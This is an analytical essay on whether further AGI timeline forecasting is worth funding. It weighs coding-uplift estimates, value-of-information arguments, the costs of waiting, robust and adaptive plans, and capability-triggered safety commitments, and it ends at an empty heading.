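Bio Anchors (Cotra's 2020 model based on computing power) and *AI 2027* both use many detailed estimates. The blogger nostalgebraist has complained that such work rests on a few assumptions, such as that Moore's law will continue or that AI can cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own software. A commenter who built on this complaint thought these assumptions largely determined the forecast dates, and that refining the other estimates was mostly a waste of time.

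The AI Futures Project's task-length method depends on guesses about how long a task an automated coder would need to be able to complete and how much the trend in task length will accelerate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it isn't even clear that any finite length would be enough.

The group has since added two measures, coding uplift and revenue. It prefers uplift because the level an automated coder would need is much less uncertain. If the required task length is ten times as long as expected, that adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time. Raising the required uplift from his estimate of 20 to the full model's median of 32 adds less than four months. Revenue is easier to check than an engineer's impression of their own speed, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt the product.

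The simple uplift model makes it possible to see which input matters most:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's estimates the answer is 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | His estimate | Alternative | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift needed | 20 | 32, the full model's median | 25 |
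| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 |
| Uplift now | 2 | 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Uplift now | 2 | 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 33 |

Today's uplift makes the largest difference, with 20 months between the two alternatives. The true range is probably narrower. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study, and Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, a careful trial could measure today's uplift within months, whereas many questions in the conditional trees study won't have answers for decades.

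Staff surveys are more useful for estimating the doubling time than the size of the uplift. If employees always exaggerate the gain from AI by the same factor, their answers will overstate the uplift but give the right growth rate. A funder who wants to improve this forecast should therefore pay for a trial to measure the uplift and repeat a cheap survey to track its growth.

This supports only part of the complaint about decisive assumptions. Refining the estimate of the required uplift would achieve little, as the complaint implies, but measuring the current uplift could move the date by a year. The largest assumption is that growth will stay exponential until the automated coder arrives, and measuring the current uplift cannot test that.

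Forecasters can also fail to recognise a good question. METR's November report on Anthropic described a large speed-up that the group had thought very unlikely in August, and it moved their forecasts a long way. The movement score uses the forecasters' own probabilities, so it is too low for questions on which they are confident and wrong. Asking people who disagree to score the same questions would help.

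### Indicators for the main disagreements

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement about AGI into three parts: whether current methods can reach it, how quickly capabilities will then grow, and how fast AI will spread through the economy. Their RAND report also recommends things to monitor, which roughly match these parts as follows.

| Disagreement | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Whether current methods can reach AGI | Length of tasks AI completes alone, and scores on tests that developers can't see |
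| How quickly capabilities will grow | How much of AI research AI has automated, and how much help researchers say they get from it |
| How fast the economy will change | Job losses and productivity |

They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. AI companies are in the best position to measure it, but may not want to share the results with competitors or regulators. Outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs, which is much less reliable.

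Two of their examples come with thresholds. Planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Reaching either threshold would be evidence for earlier dates, so planners should also decide in advance what would count as evidence for later ones, such as a year in which the length of tasks AI can complete barely grew.

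### Whether AI can supply the conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to spend more time on conditional questions tied to choices, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. These forecasts are difficult. Participants in the conditional trees study often contradicted themselves at first, for example by implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction alone.

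AI could produce such forecasts in bulk. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and several companies already sell conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters on these questions and would improve gradually. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

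A government may not be able to learn the effect of its policy from a conditional forecast, even an accurate one. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an earlier date for AGI if the United States tightens its chip export controls than if it doesn't. The controls might still slow AI down. The date could be earlier because the government is more likely to tighten them when AI is already advancing quickly.

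One way to separate the two is to forecast every combination of the policy and the other relevant circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

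AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one. Some experts doubt that AI is especially hard to forecast, but if it is, thousands of cheap conditional forecasts could all be wrong in the same direction. Before relying on such forecasts for timelines, a funder should test them on conditional questions about AI that will have answers within a few months.

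## Why returns fall as estimates are refined, and what waiting reveals

A trial measuring how much AI helps programmers today could move a published forecast by a year. But forecasts have already moved by decades, and few decisions depend as much on a further shift of one year. Further research may therefore be worth less than the research already done. Waiting is also an alternative to research, because new AI systems will reveal something about timelines even if nobody pays for a study.

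### The update that made AGI worth planning for

Brundage (2022) argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that timeline research had already delivered much of its value. The early work was meant to inform decisions and to convince people that it was reasonable to plan for AGI. By July 2022, he thought the second goal had largely been met. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI this century plausible, official government reports mentioned it without dismissing it, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously. The remaining work was to raise confidence, refine definitions and reconcile surveys that gave different dates for differently worded questions. Brundage didn't know how much effort was going into timelines, so he didn't say how much of it people should redirect.

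One commenter under the post went further and thought that almost none of the work so far should have been a priority. In the commenter's view, it is valuable to learn that the chance of AGI by 2100, or by 2050, is at least 10% rather than 1%. It matters much less whether the chance by 2050 is one third or two thirds, and even less whether the chances are 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, or 30% and 80%. The commenter also thought that reaching 10% for the century takes very little evidence, because anyone who gives a lower figure has to be more than 90% sure that neither deep learning nor anything that follows it will produce AGI by then.

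This ranking makes sense for someone deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, because the switch point for that decision is probably below 10% and the later updates don't affect it. But the later updates do affect budgets. Suppose, as in Shulman's rule, that the best budget is proportional to the probability, at $100 million for each percentage point. A funder who believes 1% when the evidence supports 10% spends $100 million instead of $1 billion, and loses the equivalent of about $1.4 billion. A funder who believes one third when the evidence supports two thirds loses about $1.3 billion, because the relative error is smaller but the budget is much larger. Even believing 15% instead of 30% costs about $580 million. The commenter's order still holds for budgets, but the first update is worth only slightly more than the update from one third to two thirds.

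### From decades to years

Someone else in the discussion asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. Forecasts have since moved a long way toward the earlier date. In an essay for Forethought, Ord reports that Metaculus's expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, and cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30. Now many people with long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

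This second large update was clearly worth having. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, a ten-year project has an 87% chance of finishing before AI arrives when the median is 50 years away, and a 25% chance when it is 5 years away. A project that triples someone's impact is worth starting only if that chance is above 33%, so the update reverses the decision. Moving the median from 5 years to 6 would raise the chance only to 31%, which would not change the decision.

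Brundage may therefore have said too early that the main gains were complete, although part of the shift came before his post. The Metaculus median was already 2039 by the end of 2022. But the shift doesn't show that more research would have been worthwhile, because forecasters were mostly reacting to AI systems that anyone could try.

A technical safety researcher who replied to Brundage suggested why precision might become more valuable as AGI gets closer. With five years left, the researcher would scale up the best current safety methods, flaws included; with ten, work on new concepts; and with twenty, concentrate on building the field and mentoring people. The researcher thought the ratio between two timelines mattered more than the difference in years, so distinguishing 5 years from 10 was very important, and distinguishing 20 from 25 much less so. A five-year error is a tenth of the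 remaining time if the median estimate is 50 years away, but all of it if the median is five years away. The researcher guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines useful for choosing their projects.

### Small errors near the best choice

Some choices can be adjusted smoothly, such as the share of a fund to spend this year. Let *x* be the choice someone makes and *x\** the best one. A smooth payoff curve is level at its peak, so for small mistakes the loss depends on the square of the distance from the peak:

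loss ≈ ½ · *c* · (*x* − *x\**)²

Here *c* measures how sharply the curve bends. If an error of *e* years in the forecast moves the choice by *b* × *e*, then

loss ≈ ½ · *c* · *b*² · *e*²

Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, which removes 75% of the original loss. Halving it again cuts the loss to a sixteenth, which removes only another 18.75% of the original loss. A third halving removes less than 5%.

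Each improvement also tends to take more work than the one before. When errors come from random noise in measurements, halving them takes four times as many observations. Someone who starts with one observation needs three more for the first halving, and each removes an average of 25% of the original loss. The second halving takes another 12, which remove an average of about 1.6% each. Many errors in timeline forecasts come from a model's assumptions, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't reduce those.

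The square rule is only approximate for large errors. If a funder follows Shulman's rule with an estimate that is half what it should be, the first halving of the error removes 80% of the loss and the second removes another 15%, which is close to the square rule.

In *Flat-earth economics* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), the economist David Pannell describes how much lime farmers should spread on acidic soil. In one part of Western Australia, the most profitable amount was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5% of the maximum. Using no lime was far worse. A farmer therefore gains a lot from learning roughly how much to use, but almost nothing from learning that the best figure is 2.7. Pannell (2006) concluded in *Flat Earth Economics* that information used for this kind of refinement is often worth little. Similarly, in Cook's spending model, changes in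 credence of less than ten percentage points bring almost no gain.

### When a little evidence is worth nothing

Either-or choices don't follow the square rule. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, use the example of someone deciding whether to insure a valuable object, and for how much. The insurer charges a fixed fee, so people who think a loss is unlikely buy nothing. A small piece of news about the risk is worthless to them, because even bad news wouldn't make them buy. People who already have a policy adjust their cover slightly in response to the news, and its value to them grows with the square of its size. The news is worth most to people who are undecided, because any news settles their decision, and its value to them is proportional to its size.

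The table applies this to the choice between the Fast and Slow plans. The study is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of "soon" by the amount shown. The last column is for a hypothetical adjustable choice, scaled to match the third column when the chance moves by eight points.

| Movement, up or down | Either-or choice, starting at 40% | Either-or choice, starting at the switch point | Adjustable choice |
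|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 2 points | 0 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 4 points | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 8 points | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Unless an estimate is already at the point where the best decision switches, doubling a small movement in it either more than doubles the movement's value or leaves that value at zero. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends their result.

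If a signal is pure noise, the decision-maker takes the same action whatever the reading. If the signal becomes very slightly informative, each reading is a little more likely in some states of the world than in others, but the signal is still worth nothing unless it changes the action. The decision-maker could adjust the action slightly after each reading, but the original action was already the best one, so a slight adjustment gains almost nothing. This argument requires the probabilities of the readings to change smoothly and the best action not to jump, so it fails for someone at a switch point.

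If the first unit of information is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, returns must rise over some range before they level off at the value of perfect information.

For the organisation that starts with a 10% chance of "soon", a single study that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing. If it orders several such studies at once and their errors are independent, two are worth 0.11, three 0.25, five 0.42 and seven 0.54. At a price of 0.09 per study, the organisation should buy none, but at 0.08 it should buy five. Someone with a confident view of timelines should therefore either fund a substantial programme or leave the subject alone, since one modest study would probably be wasted. However, real timeline studies share much of their data and many of their assumptions, so five would be worth less than 0.42.

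A small amount of research can still be useful if it has a chance of producing a decisive result. De Lara and Gossner consider someone watching for a rare event that would move their estimate past the point where their decision changes. Even a brief period of watching has some value, roughly in proportion to its length. Whitmeyer (2024) proves a more general result in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If the amount of information is measured by how far beliefs are expected to move, and the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount, marginal returns never rise, and even the first unit is worth something.

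For the organisation that starts at 40%, a study that moves the estimate two points up or down has no value. Another study might have a 1% chance of raising the estimate to 60% and otherwise barely move it. The average squared movement is the same, but this study is worth 0.024. A funder with little money should prefer a small chance of a finding that would change the plan to a certain but slight refinement.

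### The cost of waiting for free evidence

In the original Fast and Slow example, acting now on the study that is right 75% of the time is worth 9.5. Suppose that in a year the organisation will have free evidence that is right 90% of the time. Choosing then would be worth 10.52 if the delay did not reduce the payoff. Waiting is better only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 9.7%, the reduction that brings 10.52 down to 9.5.

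The cost of delay also determines how much the 75% study is worth:

| Cost of waiting a year | Best option without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait, for 9.99 | 0 |
| 15% | Wait, for 8.94 | 0.56 |
| 25% | Choose Slow now, for 8.0 | 1.5 |

If the loss from waiting is only 5%, the organisation should wait even if someone gives it the study. The study wouldn't help a year later either, because the organisation should follow the 90% evidence whenever the two disagree. Research now is most valuable to people who would lose a lot by waiting.

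Delay probably does more damage if AI arrives soon. If delay does no damage when AI arrives late, waiting is still better as long as it reduces the payoff when AI arrives soon by less than 28%. Suppose that payoff is proportional to the time available for work. If AI was five years away, a one-year delay would reduce the payoff by a fifth, so the organisation should wait. If AI was three years away, the delay would reduce it by a third, and the organisation should act on the study it has.

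Ord doubts that such good evidence will arrive in time. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are happening, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If a year's wait produced evidence that was right just 80% of the time, waiting would be worthwhile only if it reduced the payoff by less than 3.5%.

An uneventful year also gives an organisation that already prefers Slow no reason to switch. Suppose it spreads its 40% chance of "soon" evenly over the next four years. If a year passes without AI arriving, and the organisation learns nothing else, the chance of AI arriving in the remaining three falls to 33%, which strengthens the case for Slow. Evidence for switching to Fast would have to come from rapid progress in AI, and by then there may be little time left for Fast to work.

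Somebody still has to pay for the evidence that a funder gets free by waiting. METR had to measure time horizons and investigate how fast Anthropic was progressing before anyone else could update on the results. A single funder can wait for other people's measurements, but if every funder waited, there would be fewer measurements.

Waiting is especially harmful to projects that grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago and not understanding what he meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. If a movement grows by more than about 11% a year, starting a year late leaves it more than 9.7% smaller at every later date. On the figures in the example, the founders of such a movement should start now instead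 of waiting for better evidence.

### Starting with the plan that is easier to change

An organisation can also start one plan now and change it when more evidence arrives. Delaney argues that moving from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones is easier than the reverse, because if AI turns out to be far away, there is time to develop a new strategy. He adds that some long-term plans, such as building a community, need years of continuous work and can't be rushed at the end.

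The Fast and Slow example can include both points. Suppose the organisation starts one plan, then receives the free 90% evidence and can switch. If AI arrives late, switching from Fast to Slow achieves 11, slightly less than the 12 from starting with Slow. If AI arrives soon, switching from Slow to Fast achieves 4, compared with 10 from starting with Fast. A mistaken switch achieves the same as following the wrong plan from the start.

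When the organisation can switch plans with little loss, starting with Fast is worth 9.98 and starting with Slow 8.36, even though Slow was the better choice when it couldn't switch. The 75% study becomes worthless because Fast is the better start whether the result is "soon" or "late", although after a "late" result the margin is narrow, at 10.26 against 10.18.

The study can regain its value if Delaney's caveat applies. If Slow depends on years of continuous work, so that switching to it later achieves only 8, the two starting plans are equally good, at 8.36 each, and the study is worth 1.17. An organisation unsure whether to pay for timeline research should therefore find out how much of its long-term plan it could still achieve after a late start.

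Delaney leans towards planning for dates around the 30th percentile of a forecast, earlier than the median. Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. One forum commenter had seen many people abandon decades-long plans for ones lasting three to ten years, and hoped they would return to the longer plans if AGI hadn't arrived in a few years. If they keep deciding that AGI is too close, they will never start the work that Delaney says can't be rushed.

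## Strategies meant to work whatever the date

An organisation whose plan would work well whether advanced AI arrived in 2028 or 2045 would not have to choose which date to prepare for. Some people who work on AI policy and safety think such plans already exist, and that much of the effort going into timelines would do more good if it went into carrying out those plans.

### Work that needs doing on any forecast

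Brundage thought the right actions were mostly the same across the range of AGI timelines he considered reasonable, though he accepted that someone who expected AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expected it in a hundred. These actions included more rigorous assessment of the risks of AI systems, better coordination between the companies building them, serious regulation, basic research on safety and policy, and getting competent, well-intentioned people into companies and governments. He wanted all of this done as quickly as possible, and much of it would also help with the systems of 2022. He also thought people could raise the alarm without a date for AGI, because existing systems were already frightening enough to persuade most people who hadn't made up their minds.

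He also recalled that having a good forecast hadn't helped him and his colleagues at OpenAI prepare very much. Between 2020 and 2022, they were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They still had to examine each new system and its risks, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated, and explain the problem to people who had ignored the earlier projections.

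This is a fairly demanding test, since an insider who knows what will happen in the next two years has better information than most timeline studies could provide. But Brundage and his colleagues had already chosen their jobs, and a forecast is more useful to someone still deciding where to work or what to fund.

His list also leaves open what to do first. Someone choosing between helping to draft a regulation this year and spending six years on basic research might agree that both are worthwhile, but would still want to know how likely AGI is within six years. A government or large foundation can pay for everything on the list at once, so the argument suits them better than it suits an individual choosing a career.

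### The time it takes to finish

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), estimated in 2022 how close AGI would have to be for its date to affect what researchers should do. He thought they would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy their best current idea. If AGI was further away than that, he thought they should work on better ideas and a deeper understanding of the problem, whether they had 10 years or 100. For recruiting and training new researchers, his cut-off was about five years. He accepted that the difference between 10 years and 100 might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but he thought it changed few decisions.

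When asked whether he would care about timelines if deployment took five years instead of 18 months, he said he would care about the chance of AGI within roughly five years, but still mostly not about whether it was 30 years away or 100. So his general rule is that timelines matter when AGI might arrive before the current work is finished.

In 2022 this made most timeline research irrelevant to Wentworth's choice, because most forecasters were very confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. Under his own exception, the choice now depends on whose forecast is right. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave between a 35% and a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, about 14 months away. An alignment researcher who believes them should seriously consider getting the best existing idea ready, while one who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel,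 which gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, should keep looking for better ideas.

Some of Wentworth's readers objected in 2022 that alignment researchers have more than two options, since many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Others thought that a short timeline makes the first dangerous AI more likely to resemble current systems. Wentworth agreed that the design was highly relevant but thought people should study it directly, because the design that succeeds first determines the date, not the other way round. But learning about the date can also help predict the design, as one reader's counterexample shows. If the world lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to invent a different design.

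### Plans that survive a new forecast

Elmore thinks a strategy that changes with every forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. In April 2025 she thought it had been clear for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. A supporter added that forecasters will never be very confident about how AI will go, so a plan has to work even if the forecast behind it is wrong. The supporter thought slowing AI down would work in more futures than anything else.

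This is sound advice about small updates. If moving a median forecast by two months overturns a plan, the plan was probably only slightly better than the alternative, so switching gains very little and may waste work already done. But a good plan can still depend on whether AGI is three years away or fifteen.

Campaigning for a pause has timing problems of its own. One commenter, who didn't work on a pause, said a campaigner would want to know how soon a frightening accident might change public opinion, whether it would come while people could still act on it, what to prepare beforehand, and how quickly to use the campaign's money and people.

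Shulman worried that asking for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it mattered most. Besides Elmore's reply, there were two others. One was that winning a pause now would make later ones easier, based on research showing that American presidents' successes in Congress tend to bring more success. But a movement that asks for a pause for five years without getting one has no victory to build on. The other reply was that a pause is very unlikely until AI becomes a leading political issue, so campaigning now mainly lays the groundwork. If so, campaigners should save their biggest push for a surge in public concern, which they can watch for without a forecast of AGI.

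### Adding a third plan to the example

A plan that works at any date reduces the value of a forecast, and the Fast and Slow example can show by how much. Suppose the organisation, which puts the chance of "soon" at 40%, finds a third plan, Steady.

| | AI arrives soon (40%) | AI arrives late (60%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Slow | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Steady | 8 | 10 | 9.2 |

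Steady has the highest average, 9.2, for an organisation that doesn't know the date. It is never the best plan once the date is known, so an organisation that could learn the date before choosing would still pick Fast or Slow, whichever suited that date, and would expect 11.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 11.2 − 9.2 = 2.0, down from 3.2.

The value of imperfect evidence falls much further. If a study that is right 75% of the time points to "soon", the chance of "soon" rises to two thirds. Fast and Steady both average 8.67 at that probability, so the organisation gains nothing by switching from Steady to Fast. If the study points to "late", the chance of "soon" falls to 18%. Slow then averages 10.18 and Steady 9.64, so switching to Slow gains about 0.55. The probability of a "late" result is also 0.55, so the study is worth 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3, compared with 1.5 when there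 were only two plans.

| Study is right | Value with Fast and Slow | Value with Steady as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Steady has the highest average for anyone who puts the chance of "soon" between 25% and 67%. A study that is right less than two thirds of the time can't move this organisation's estimate out of that range, so it is worth nothing. A good new timeline study would probably be right only 55% to 65% of the time, so a plan like Steady could make it worthless.

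Now suppose the third plan achieves only 6 if AI arrives soon and 8 if it arrives late. Its results vary with the date no more than Steady's do, but its average is 7.2. Slow has a higher average than this plan whenever the chance of "soon" is below 50%, and Fast does whenever the chance is above a third, so nobody who wants the highest average should choose it. The organisation goes back to Slow, perfect information is worth 3.2 again, and the 75% study is worth 1.5.

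A plan therefore has to be good as well as insensitive to the date. If a plan's two payoffs differ by 2, as Steady's do, they have to be higher than 6.8 and 8.8 for this organisation to choose it over Slow without further evidence. Dividing the budget equally between Fast and Slow isn't enough. If results are proportional to spending, the mixture achieves 6 and 9, an average of 7.8. To do better, a plan needs something that is useful at both dates, such as staff who can do either kind of work.

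### Choosing without agreed probabilities

These calculations start from a probability of "soon", and forecasters disagree about that probability. Robert Lempert, who studies long-term planning, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences.

He developed a method for such cases, called robust decision making, with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, and they explain it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). Planners start with a proposed plan and use a computer to search a large and varied set of plausible futures for ones in which the plan would fail. Then they revise the plan and test it again. Without this method, planners usually predict the future first and then look for the best action. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert,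 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions instead of better predictions.

Failure here means high regret. A strategy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert and his co-authors also want the regret to stay small when people with different values judge the results.

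| Plan | Regret if AI arrives soon | Regret if AI arrives late | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Steady (8 and 10) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Weaker third plan (6 and 8) | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

As before, the lowest average regret equals the value of perfect information, so adding Steady lowers both from 3.2 to 2.0.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities, to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Without Steady, an organisation that followed this rule would pick the weaker third plan, whose regret never exceeds 4, even though that plan doesn't have the highest average at any probability of "soon". Savage knew that his rule could go wrong. Very unlikely disasters can influence the choice too much, and group members can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give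 to different futures. He meant the rule for cases where everyone is certain that even the largest loss under some plans would be acceptably small.

The RAND method is less mechanical. Planners see the futures in which each plan does badly and judge which ones matter most. If they use probabilities, they should ask how different these would have to be to change the decision. Steady stops being the best choice only if the chance of "soon" is below 25% or above 67%. If "soon" means within five years, Ord's one in five is low enough to favour Slow. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030 when Ord described his forecast, should have chosen Steady. A robust plan can therefore reduce the question to whether the probability is above or below a known figure, but the forecast still matters to some people.

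### The argument over *AI 2027*

A dispute about forecasting models ended in near agreement about robust plans. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code behind the *AI 2027* scenario and found its structure poorly justified. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, drew six curves for the length of tasks AI can complete. All six arguably fitted the data, given plausible reasons to ignore some of it. Their forecasts for the arrival of superhuman AI programmers ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never. The earliest forecast date, mid-2026, has now passed, but the other curves still span a very wide range.

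titotal endorsed none of the curves and advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong. Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that he basically agreed. With some exceptions, he didn't think people should do things that would go badly wrong if AI took a long time. But he pointed out that titotal had given no probability for AGI by, say, 2030, and he thought it was hard to follow a robust plan without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities were.

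How much someone needs to know about the odds depends on the decision. To rule out spending all their savings by 2028, they need only believe that AI might well arrive later than that. To choose between two jobs, neither of which would ruin them, they need some idea of the probabilities. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested consulting a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight. His suggestion is close to the RAND method, but it relies on weighting the models, which supports Lifland's point.

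Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, doubted that the field has good robust plans. In *The practical value of flawed models*, she gave the example of someone choosing a policy career. If AGI is a few years away, they might go into state politics or work with the current administration immediately. If it is 30 years away, they might build up expertise in industry or a federal institution. A compromise would probably do poorly in both cases, like the organisation that splits its budget between Fast and Slow. Ma compared this to a corner solution in economics, where the best choice lies at an extreme. Even rough evidence about the odds or the payoffs can then be very valuable.

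Ma also objected to treating inaction as the safe choice, since staying in an ordinary job is a bet that AI won't change much soon. Outside governance, she thought some hedges were reasonable, such as saving less for a few years. She thought even a talented computer science student who left university to work on AI safety would be fine if AI took decades. She didn't measure any of these benefits, and some people in policy could probably find work that is useful whether AI comes soon or in decades. But her examples show why anyone who recommends a robust plan should be able to name one.

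### Triggers in place of dates

Lempert, Popper and Bankes think robust plans usually have to be adaptive. For example, a firm might launch a product in a test market, then expand if the product sells and withdraw it if it doesn't. The firm doesn't need to predict sales, but it has to decide what to measure and how to respond. In their RAND book, they recommend watching for "signposts", observations that warn planners to change what they are doing.

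Many AI companies use dangerous capabilities as signposts. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put specified protections in place if its AI becomes capable of a specified harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. Researchers first work out how someone could use AI to cause severe harm and which capabilities that would take. They then choose a test score above which the harm becomes possible. The company can argue that a model scoring below this threshold needs no special protection. If a model scores higher, the company tightens security around it and restricts what users can do with it.

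The promise applies whether AI reaches the threshold in 2027 or 2040. But the protections take time to build, so Shah and colleagues suggest using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold to decide when to prepare them.

A simple formula shows what a planner needs to know. If a capability becomes dangerous at level *L*, doubles every *d* months, and the protection takes *m* months to build, work has to start when the capability reaches

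*L* / 2^(*m*/*d*)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and protection against it takes a year to build. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, work has to start when AI can complete 20-hour tasks. If it doubles every five and a half months, work can wait until 35 hours. But if work starts at 20 hours and the doubling time then falls to two months, only six months will be left to build the protection.

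Planners who use a trigger therefore need to estimate how fast AI is improving instead of the arrival date. Changes to the estimated rate of improvement were also the largest source of change in Kokotajlo's April forecast. Cautious planners could allow for a doubling time of two months by starting when AI can complete tasks that take people 2.5 hours. If the doubling time stayed at four months, they would start a year earlier than necessary. By METR's measure, AI had already passed 2.5 hours at an 80% success rate by May 2026.

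Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and spread quickly among consumers, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments and decide when to revisit a plan.

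This history is limited evidence about if-then commitments, because governments hadn't promised to do anything when AI passed a professional examination. It is better evidence that we shouldn't expect a milestone to persuade people who have made no commitment. Reviews also have a weakness. Lempert and his co-authors note that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. Promising a review would be an easy way to do this, unless the promise included a deadline and the options to consider.

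### Which policies can wait for evidence

For governments, Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to the evidence that should guide its timing.

| Policy | Evidence to act on | Advice about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Dangerous capabilities, tested before release | Assume the shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Research, skills and computing infrastructure | None in particular | Invest continuously, whatever the timeline |
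| Help for workers | Job losses, wages and productivity | Respond to observed effects, but build the systems in advance |

They recommend some investments on any timeline, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI will arrive early, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it won't. Officials should state which timeline they are assuming and plan when to check that assumption.

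The advice on workers shows why a trigger isn't enough by itself. A government can wait for job losses before it increases payments, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the retraining programmes. If it started that work only after AI had suddenly replaced many workers, it would be too late.

Assuming a short timeline when planning for security is a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Building AI testing capacity too early wastes some money, but being unprepared for a dangerous capability could do far more harm. Sarma and colleagues recognise that people could use this reasoning to justify almost any precaution. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups or stop people using AI for defence, and nobody can count the innovations that such rules discourage.

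Their advice on research also depends much more on values than on dates. Whatever the timeline, they want America to keep supporting AI research, while Elmore wants an indefinite pause on the most advanced AI. A government would struggle to do both. A better estimate of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is largely about how dangerous the technology is and how much a country gains by leading in it.

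Sarma and colleagues argue that even adaptable institutions depend on better forecasting. They say officials need leading indicators to know what to watch, reliable tests to distinguish real progress from flaws in measurement, and a record of trends to know when to reconsider a policy. This is a good argument for measuring AI's capabilities but a weaker one for refining the date of AGI, since they also say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little practical difference to decision-makers.

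That goes too far, since an American presidential term ends between those dates. It also fits poorly with their warning that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They propose starting now and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. An official who follows that advice is already using the chance of an early arrival to set priorities.

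### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

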